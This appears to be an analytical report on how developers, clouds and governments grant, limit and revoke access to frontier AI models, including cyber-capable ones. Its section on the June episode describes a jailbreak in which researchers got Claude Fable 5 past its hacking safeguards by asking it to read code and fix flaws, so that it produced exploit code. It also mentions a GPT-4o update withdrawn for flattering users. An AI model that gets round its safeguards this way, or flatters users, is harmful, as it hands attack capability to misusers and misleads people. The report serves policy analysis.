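In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its more permissive cyber models under zero data retention, especially for customers on third-party platforms, where it may have "less direct visibility" into the user, the environment or the purpose of a request. A security firm testing its client's network and a criminal attacking the same network may send nearly identical prompts. OpenAI is more likely to tell them apart if it knows who is asking and can see their earlier requests.

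The cyber models went onto Bedrock despite the warning. Amazon announced both Daybreak tiers there on 11 August, one day after OpenAI introduced them. It said it had designed the service so that no one could access customers' prompts or answers, and that customers did not have to share data with OpenAI. But customers still had to enrol in Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). OpenAI therefore kept a say over who could use the models.

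Bedrock also turns the tiers into separate products. On OpenAI's own API, an approved customer switches on Daybreak Blue with a setting in each request. On Bedrock, the customer requests a model named "gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol". AWS can then enforce the tier by checking whether the account may use that name, as it does for Fable and Mythos.

GPT-6 Cyber had apparently not reached Bedrock by the end of November. OpenAI's help page gave Bedrock names only for the GPT-5.6 versions of Daybreak, and did not explain why. GPT-5.6 Cyber took a day to reach Bedrock, so its successor's absence after more than three weeks suggests a deliberate choice. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Cyber only High, one level below Critical. The Vanguard USA reports in *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* that the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber also include more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI when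 a request involves high-risk behaviour. These would be hard to reconcile with Amazon's promise that customers need not share data with OpenAI.

OpenAI plausibly withheld GPT-6 Cyber from Bedrock because it would see less there, but the evidence doesn't prove this. OpenAI had opened the model to only some Daybreak Red customers on its own API, and may have planned to add Bedrock later. It had also allowed the standard version of Astra onto Bedrock despite Astra's Critical rating.

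OpenAI allows zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber only if the customer uses Private Safety Processing. It added this safeguard to deal with the loss of visibility, rather than refusing access.

### How much a head start helps

Selective release is meant to give defenders time to prepare before others gain the same abilities. Anthropic expects abilities like Mythos Preview's to spread before long, possibly to people who aren't committed to using them safely. OpenAI describes a "narrowing window" in which defenders can prepare. If the first users repair widely used software in that time, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never get access to the model.

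After one month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their software, and together they had found more than ten thousand, by Anthropic's own count. The figures have no comparison group, so the partners might have found some of these flaws by putting the same effort into using a model already on sale.

GPT-6 Cyber's results address this doubt better. It found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that Firefox had already been tested with several generations of frontier models. A more capable model can therefore find serious flaws that earlier ones missed, which is a good reason to give defenders early access to each new generation, even after a successful head start with a previous one.

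Finding a software flaw helps only once the software's owner fixes it. Suppose a company uses a model to find 1,000 flaws in its software on the first day and fixes 80 a week. If attackers get an equally good model after nine weeks, the company will have fixed 720 flaws, leaving 280 for them to find. Doubling the number of flaws it finds would not protect the company any sooner, but hiring more people to write and test fixes would. Its customers also have to install the updates, and hospitals and factories often run old software for years.

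Repairs are harder to measure than discoveries. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched everything in OpenAI's preview of GPT-6 Cyber, while Help Net Security reports that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. Anthropic promised much more detail about Mythos Preview's discoveries once patches were widely in use. Waiting is sensible because a published list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but it also means that outsiders cannot yet check how much safer the software became during the head start.

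### Incumbents, allies and everyone else

Ten of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners were large American companies, and the other was the Linux Foundation. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, so early access could help them compete with smaller firms that had to wait. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds, and Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. This doesn't prove that Anthropic picked its partners for commercial reasons, but a company that helps distribute the model is well placed to be among its first users.

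There is a good safety reason to start with large companies. A flaw in Windows or the Linux kernel affects far more people than a flaw in one firm's booking system, so anyone trying to protect the most people with 50 invitations would probably invite Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. This argument is strongest for companies that maintain software others use, and weaker for JPMorganChase, because repairs to its own systems mainly protect the bank and its customers. Still, a successful attack on such a large bank could do wide damage.

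The June expansion made the group less American. It now includes organisations in more than 15 countries, which still leaves out most of the world. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion and already excludes Chinese companies from all its models, so organisations in US-allied countries seem more likely to get access than those elsewhere. A hospital in Shanghai still benefits when a Glasswing partner fixes flaws in Linux, but it gets no help with software that only Chinese hospitals use. That software will be an easier target if attackers obtain a similar model.

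Cost can also exclude people who have permission to use a model. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel with GPT-6 Cyber cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Few volunteer projects could pay for that. Anthropic's credits and OpenAI's offer of free searches for open-source software help, but these subsidies also let the developer choose which projects get the most thorough search.

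OpenAI's programme reaches more people than Glasswing, including thousands of security professionals, but its criteria are less objective than those it proposed in April. Reviewers now also weigh "risk considerations" and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. This favours established companies, which can cite their customers and published research, over talented students, who may have only a passport to submit.

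Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The objection is serious for tasks that open models can do, because refusing a verified defender does little to stop an attacker. It is less convincing for tasks that only GPT-6 Cyber can do, because opening the model to everyone would give attackers an ability they lack. The right limit for Blue therefore depends on how good open models are, and OpenAI would need to loosen it as those models improve.

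Small organisations often have no security staff who could apply for any of these programmes. A dental practice or a village water company relies on an outside firm, which can use Daybreak to test a client's systems with the client's permission. The firm can't build Daybreak into a service that its clients use themselves, though OpenAI directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. The ban on passing on access makes resale and anonymous misuse harder, but it also means a small client has to wait until its supplier has time to check its systems.

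## When a developer cuts off a customer or an intermediary

A company that builds its product on someone else's model can lose access to that model. Anthropic restricted the coding app Windsurf's access to its models in June 2025, and OpenAI gave notice to the coding app Cursor in August 2026. Anthropic objected to Windsurf's expected buyer, and OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner. Neither developer publicly accused the app itself of misusing its models.

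### Windsurf

In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Many of Windsurf's users wrote code with Claude, so the deal would have made Anthropic a supplier to its main competitor. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, it did not give Windsurf direct access. In early June Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, said Anthropic had cut nearly all the capacity it sold Windsurf for the older Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice.

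Some Windsurf users kept access to Claude. Windsurf bought capacity from other providers, but not enough for everyone, so it removed Claude from its free plan. Users could also enter their own Anthropic API key and pay Anthropic directly.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two commercial reasons for limiting Windsurf's access to Claude. He said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, which was planning to buy Windsurf, and that Anthropic wanted to keep its scarce computing power for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Cognition, another AI company, bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. Windsurf's users had worse access to Claude for about six weeks.

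### Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, announced in June that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion. It wanted a coding agent to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

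OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a new level of responsibility for how people used Astra, which it was about to release.

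The notice period was 76 days, the longest the contract allowed. During that time, Cursor could keep the models it already had but would get no new ones.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had by then renamed the app Grok Build, and that the app now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

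So the shutdown never took effect, but Cursor's customers did lose early access to new models. Astra went on sale in September, and they apparently could not choose it from Cursor's own menu until the December agreement.

### The other routes into Cursor

Even if OpenAI had gone ahead in November, its models would still have worked in parts of Cursor. According to an OpenAI help page, users could keep them by entering their own OpenAI API key, installing OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, or connecting Cursor to an account with a cloud or gateway. The page named Amazon Bedrock and Azure, and listed OpenRouter and Vercel as services that might also work.

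A user's own key or gateway account covered only Cursor's chat and its agent on the user's computer. Cursor supplies or routes the models for autocomplete, automatic model selection, scheduled tasks and cloud agents, so the user's key or account did not cover them. A programmer who used only the chat would have noticed little beyond a separate bill, but a team that relied on GPT to fix bugs overnight through Cursor's cloud agents would have had to pick another model or move the work elsewhere.

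### Safety, rivalry or bargaining

OpenAI had some reason to distrust SpaceX, part of which had already trained on OpenAI's outputs without permission. SpaceX's coding app, Cursor, handles a model's answers in bulk. Requiring Cursor's users to use their own OpenAI accounts would not have removed the risk entirely, because their text would still have passed through the app. But OpenAI would have had a direct contract with each customer and could have closed one account without affecting the others.

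The decision also suited OpenAI commercially. Users who followed OpenAI's instructions would have paid it directly or moved to Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. OpenAI and Musk had also just fought a lawsuit in which he sought $150 billion.

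The December agreement makes the motive harder to judge. OpenAI gave SpaceX access to Astra as well, even though SpaceX was still a competitor with the same record of broken terms. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. If the new protections would stop SpaceX from distilling OpenAI's models, OpenAI's original concern was probably sincere, and the threat of a cut-off may have helped OpenAI get them. If they add little, the dispute was more likely about money or the feud with Musk. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the terms.

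TechCrunch speculated, according to Clubic, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent its data centres. Nobody has confirmed either. TechCrunch also reported that Anthropic already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. This might help explain why Claude stayed in Cursor after SpaceX bought the company, although Anthropic had restricted Windsurf before any sale to a competitor was complete.

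### Other private cut-offs

In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own API access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety tests. This exception separates the two motives more clearly than anything in the Cursor case, because Anthropic stopped the competitive use but still allowed safety testing.

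In January 2026 Anthropic blocked third-party coding tools, including OpenCode, that imitated its own program, Claude Code, to use customers' Claude subscriptions. It gave no warning, and its filters also banned some customers by mistake. Anthropic's staff said the tools broke the company's terms and produced unusual traffic that made problems hard to diagnose. Price probably mattered too, since a subscription costs heavy users much less than paying per token. Customers could still use the same models in the same tools with an ordinary API key, which suggests that Anthropic did not consider the tools themselves dangerous.

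A cloud can also cut off a customer without the developer's involvement. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. The case was mainly about storage rather than a frontier model, but it shows that a cloud can enforce its terms without reading prompts. A customer can also move its data before a cut-off, as the unit reportedly did with the recordings weeks earlier.

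### A scale of revocation

The cases differ mostly in how many people lose access at once. The table runs from the narrowest cut-off to the broadest.

| What loses access | Who can act | How fast | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | The app or gateway; the developer if it receives a safety identifier | Minutes, once someone has identified the user | Few people, unless several share an account |
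| One key | The key's owner or the company that issued it | Minutes | Everyone whose requests use that key |
| One company | Each of its suppliers, but only for what that supplier sells | Immediately, or after a warning | The company's staff and customers |
| One intermediary | The developer or cloud that supplies it | Under five days for Windsurf; 76 days proposed for Cursor | All its users and any apps built on it |
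| One region | The developer and each cloud, separately | About two weeks in OpenAI's 2024 case | Everyone there who was using the model properly |
| One model version | Whoever runs the weights | Six months for a routine retirement at OpenAI; much less in an emergency | Everyone who built on that version |
| Everyone | The developer and every cloud that runs the model | Minutes on the developer's machines; elsewhere, as fast as the clouds act | All customers, including essential services |

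The narrow steps harm the fewest innocent users but are the easiest to evade, since a blocked user can return under a new account. Broader steps are harder to evade but cut off more innocent users, so the developer needs stronger evidence to justify them.

Cutting off an intermediary is often a poor way to stop individual misuse. If OpenAI had closed Cursor's access because 50 of its users were writing malware, all the other users would have lost GPT in Cursor's cloud agents, and the 50 could have continued in the chat window with their own keys. Cutting off an intermediary makes more sense when the intermediary itself is the problem, for example when it hides its users or trains a competing model on the answers.

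A developer's regional block can also leave its models available through a cloud provider. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other places it did not serve that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure. A developer that wants to block a whole region therefore needs its cloud providers to agree.

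A developer also depends on cloud providers to withdraw a model from everyone if they run copies of it. If Anthropic found a serious danger in one version of Claude, it could stop serving that version on its own machines within minutes, but it would have to ask AWS to switch off the copies on Bedrock, which AWS operates. A government can also order a shutdown, which binds the developer and the cloud provider if both are under its authority.

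Notice periods in supply contracts mainly protect customers from disruption, but developers most need to cut off access quickly when the danger is serious. A contract can provide for both by requiring long notice for commercial disputes and letting the developer suspend access immediately for dangerous misuse. The developer would then have an incentive to describe a commercial dispute as a safety problem. Requiring it to show its evidence to an independent arbitrator soon after the suspension would make that harder without delaying justified suspensions.

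### Retiring a model version

Developers routinely withdraw models from everyone, usually because newer ones have replaced them. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models in its API on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). It gave six months' notice. After that date, requests for GPT-5 will return an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) will stop working the same day.

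Customers who switch to the replacement models OpenAI recommends may pay more. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. Its recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5, so a customer who sends a million tokens and receives a million back would pay $6 instead of $2.25. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, may be good enough, but the customer has to test it first.

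Google instead planned to redirect requests for the retiring Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to newer models automatically from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps a customer's software running, but the answers can change without the customer having chosen a new model. An error is more disruptive, but it alerts the customer to the problem.

Clouds can also keep a model version available for longer than its developer does, or drop it sooner. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude, so a version that Anthropic has removed from its API may still run on those clouds. This helps customers who need more time, but it would be a problem if Anthropic had withdrawn the version because it was dangerous, unless its contracts required the clouds to withdraw it too.

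A developer can act much faster than it does under these schedules. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o from ChatGPT within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI could easily go back because the previous version was still available. Withdrawing a model that customers have used for a year, and that has no close substitute, would do far more damage.

### How switching weakens a cut-off

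A customer that loses access to a model can look for the same model through another channel, or for a different model that does the job. Windsurf bought Claude from other providers, and OpenAI's help page would have let Cursor's users do the same with GPT. If a cut-off is meant to keep someone away from a particular capability, getting the same model elsewhere defeats it. Switching to a different model defeats it only if that model has the capability too.

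Switching to a different model would have been easy for most of Cursor's users. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) said users who weren't attached to GPT might barely notice the change, since Cursor also offered Claude and its own models.

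The harm to a company when a developer cuts off its access to a model depends on how much the company relies on that model. Suppose one in five users leaves an app when it loses their preferred model. If 5% of users prefer that model, the app loses 1% of its users. If the whole app depends on the model, it loses 20% of its users if it can find a replacement quickly, and has to close if it can't.

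Switching models can take minutes, especially through a gateway, where the customer may only have to change the model's name. Making the new model work equally well usually takes longer. The customer has to rewrite instructions that suited the old model and test the results, and can't move a fine-tuned model to another developer. A company that wants protection from a cutoff has to test a second supplier in advance, and pay for that work even if the cutoff never happens.

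When customers can easily switch models, a developer's threat to cut them off is weaker, whatever the reason for it. Easy switching protects a company like Windsurf from losing its business over a rumour, but it also lets a careless app maker ignore a warning about misuse. For ordinary coding tasks, which several models do well, the protection seems worth more than the lost control. A cut-off still denies the customer something important if only one or two models have the capability, as with GPT-6 Cyber, and the developer has closed the other channels too.

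The law protects customers much less than a second supplier does. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's cloud-switching rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. Truell said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A company that wants its supplier to behave like an electricity network currently has to negotiate that in its contract. Cursor could do so as a large customer, but a two-person start-up probably could not.

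### Copies that nobody can recall

Published weights give a customer the strongest protection against a cut-off. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had published, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. If Moonshot had disliked Cursor's sale to SpaceX or discovered that Kimi K2.5 was dangerous, it could have refused to supply later models, but it could not have disabled the copy that Cursor already had.

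A government or an important customer can still persuade a company to stop using an open-weight model, even though no supplier can take it away. Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. If it phases them out, it will depend more on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or on its owner's Grok.

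## When governments use the channel

A government can also cut off access to a model by ordering the company that supplies it to do so. On 12 June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within five hours nobody could use them. That February the Pentagon, which had Claude running on classified networks, had made almost the opposite complaint, objecting to the limits Anthropic placed on its use.

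### Four days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards meant to stop the public from using Fable for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix any flaws in it.

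Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the government found out. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to raise it with Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about other developers' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

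The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. By Anthropic's account, officials phoned at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a threat.

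Anthropic missed that deadline, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

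### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and that the order took effect immediately.

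The problem is worse further down the chain. Suppose an American software firm has 1,000 employees, 50 of them foreign nationals, and they all use Claude through one API key. Anthropic sees one American customer, and safety identifiers do not record citizenship. Anthropic could ask the firm to exclude the 50, but the firm would need time to identify them and change its systems, and a single mistake might count as an illegal export. If the firm bought access through a gateway, Anthropic might not know the firm existed.

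The bar also covered Anthropic's staff. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that several of Anthropic's leading people were born abroad, though Reuters could not establish their citizenship. Staff needed to repair the model might therefore have required a licence to use it.

Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for a few American organisations, since it already had a list of approved users. The government later allowed this. Anyone could buy Fable, so the company probably could not have complied that evening without shutting it down for everyone.

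### What happened on each cloud

The letter was addressed to Anthropic, which had to pass the order on to AWS for the copies on Bedrock. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Older Claude models kept working.

| Channel | Switched off | Return |
|---|---|---|
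| Anthropic's own apps and API | By about 10 p.m. on 12 June | Fable on 1 July; Mythos for approved US organisations after 26 June |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12 June, by AWS at Anthropic's request | Fable worked through at least one route on 1 July |
| Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | During the same suspension | Anthropic promised on 30 June to restore access "as quickly as possible" |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding app | 12 June, in all its products | Fable on 1 July |

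GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in Copilot the same day, citing Anthropic's announcement, and told users they could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and other models. A copy of its later post saying that Fable was back survives on traeai (2026). Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft declared Claude in Foundry ready for general use on 29 June, while the two newest models were still unavailable.

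Bedrock took longer to recover than it had taken to shut down. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that in a test on 1 July, a request from Northern Virginia succeeded, but one through the worldwide route failed, and another Bedrock interface returned a message that the model didn't exist. The test doesn't show whether the suspension caused these faults, but a company whose software relied on the worldwide route or that other interface would still have been cut off that day.

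### Amazon's several roles

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also sold Claude, helped test it, and used Mythos on its own software. Amazon still took a problem with Anthropic's newest product directly to the government. Heim and colleagues worried about the opposite, that a cloud provider with a financial stake in a developer might collude with it to mislead regulators.

This is some evidence that Amazon took the jailbreak seriously, since a shutdown hurt its investment and its sales. But Amazon also sells models by Anthropic's competitors, so its interests were mixed. Jassy may not have expected his remarks to lead to export controls. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Herrera and Nolan report that an Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

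An intermediary that tests models can be a useful check on a developer because it has the expertise and access to judge the safeguards without taking the developer's word for how well they work. In June, the weakness was in handling the report. There was no agreed procedure for deciding how serious a jailbreak was, so the outcome depended on a handful of phone calls over about a day.

### The government's case

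Officials thought the jailbreak gave access to dangerous hacking abilities that weaker models lacked. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. On this account, Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when it first heard about it.

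The administration also had doubts about who was using Mythos. It had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

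Fortune (2026) cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not learn the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company. Good evidence for this would be the best justification for acting within hours, but the government has not published any.

The argument about jailbreaking applies only to Fable. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards, so its users had little need to get around them. The order makes more sense for Mythos 5 if officials were mainly worried about who had access. In that case, they could have asked Anthropic to remove the organisations they distrusted, as they had with the telecoms company.

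### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that every developer's safeguards fail against some narrow jailbreaks, and that if a single jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new model.

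It later tested eight other models on the single exploit in Amazon's report. All eight produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Moonshot's model could do the same work, blocking foreigners' access to Fable did little to keep the ability from them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders ordinarily ask.

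Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, judging by what both sides have made public. But its tests show only that other models could match what Fable did in Amazon's report, not that Fable would have done no more if someone had pushed the same technique further. A government could reasonably have asked for a pause of a few days while experts tested this. A 90-minute deadline is harder to defend. Anthropic already knew about the jailbreak from Amazon, but it says officials gave no details of the threat they saw, and it could hardly have built and tested a fix in that time.

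Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and it repeated the call on the night of the order. It wanted the government to use that power through a process set out in law, with public rules and technical evidence.

### How access came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. InfoQ (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, had said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return. That would work for a defect with a known fix, but officials were reportedly asking for safeguards that nobody could get around, which no developer knows how to build.

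The Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. A second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic supply the model to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of them as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

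A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts this 18 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they did think this of the old safeguards, the case for the order is weaker.

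Anthropic also made several promises:

- to give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. They probably mattered more to the government than the classifier, since they also apply to future models. Anthropic had reason to settle quickly because, as Bove points out, it was preparing to go public, and investors would not like a company whose products the government could turn off.

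Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparisons are right. It might score high on the last two, since it seems to have needed only ordinary questions. Two experts could still disagree about the total, but they would know which criterion they disagreed about.

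Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes another, unnamed company that launched new models on 26 June. At the government's request, the company released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No letter compelled it to do so. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation of this kind, but a company is less free to refuse when it has just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

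### Customers and allies who depended on the models

For most customers the loss was a minor inconvenience, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and the older Claude models still worked, but a few had already built on it. Legion Legaltech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order set aside. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality, which few would have had.

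Allied governments and their companies had been asking for Mythos since April so that they could find flaws in their own systems, and Axios reports that its removal set back allies' cyber capabilities. The partial return on 26 June went to organisations in the United States, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its foreign partners. Foreign defenders therefore waited longer than American ones, although no one had publicly accused most of them of wrongdoing.

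At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sat at the same table as President Trump. Amodei reportedly urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulate AI. His concern is understandable, but the order had just given other countries a good reason to want their own models.

Laws requiring companies to keep data within a country's borders would not have prevented this loss of access, though many governments use them to try to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. AWS had launched Fable on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and it revoked access in every region. A Swedish hospital could have kept all its prompts in Sweden and still lost the model, because one American company ran the machines and another controlled the right to use the weights.

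A second supplier gives some protection, but less if it is subject to the same government. A hospital that can switch from Claude to GPT is protected from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not from an order that covers all American models. It could keep running an open-weight model on its own machines even under such an order, but the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are less capable than the strongest closed ones. That gap hardly matters for ordinary paperwork, but it might matter a great deal for finding flaws in a national power grid before an attacker does.

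### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The earlier dispute was about what a customer could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted a new contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. This is a serious argument because elected governments, unlike software companies, are accountable for the use of force. Anthropic replied that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law does not yet account for software that can combine scattered records into a profile of anyone. Like any supplier, Anthropic was also free to refuse a contract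 it disliked.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The designation was meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems, and the government had never before applied it to an American business, according to Herrera and Nolan. It bars the military from using Claude and bars defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work. The ban can also affect contractors' other work, because a contractor with one set of tools for all its staff may find it simpler to drop Claude entirely.

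Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures before her. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public stance, in breach of the First Amendment. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably be harmed in the meantime but gave more weight to the military's needs. Both rulings were interim and left open whether the designation was lawful. That spring, civilian agencies could therefore use Claude, while the Pentagon could keep excluding it. In June, AsiaOne still described the blacklist as due to take effect later in the year.

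### Models inside classified networks

Part of the Pentagon's stated fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. This would be easy on an ordinary API, but a classified network has no connection to the public internet. A cloud company with the right clearances loads a copy of the weights onto machines inside the network, and everything users type stays there.

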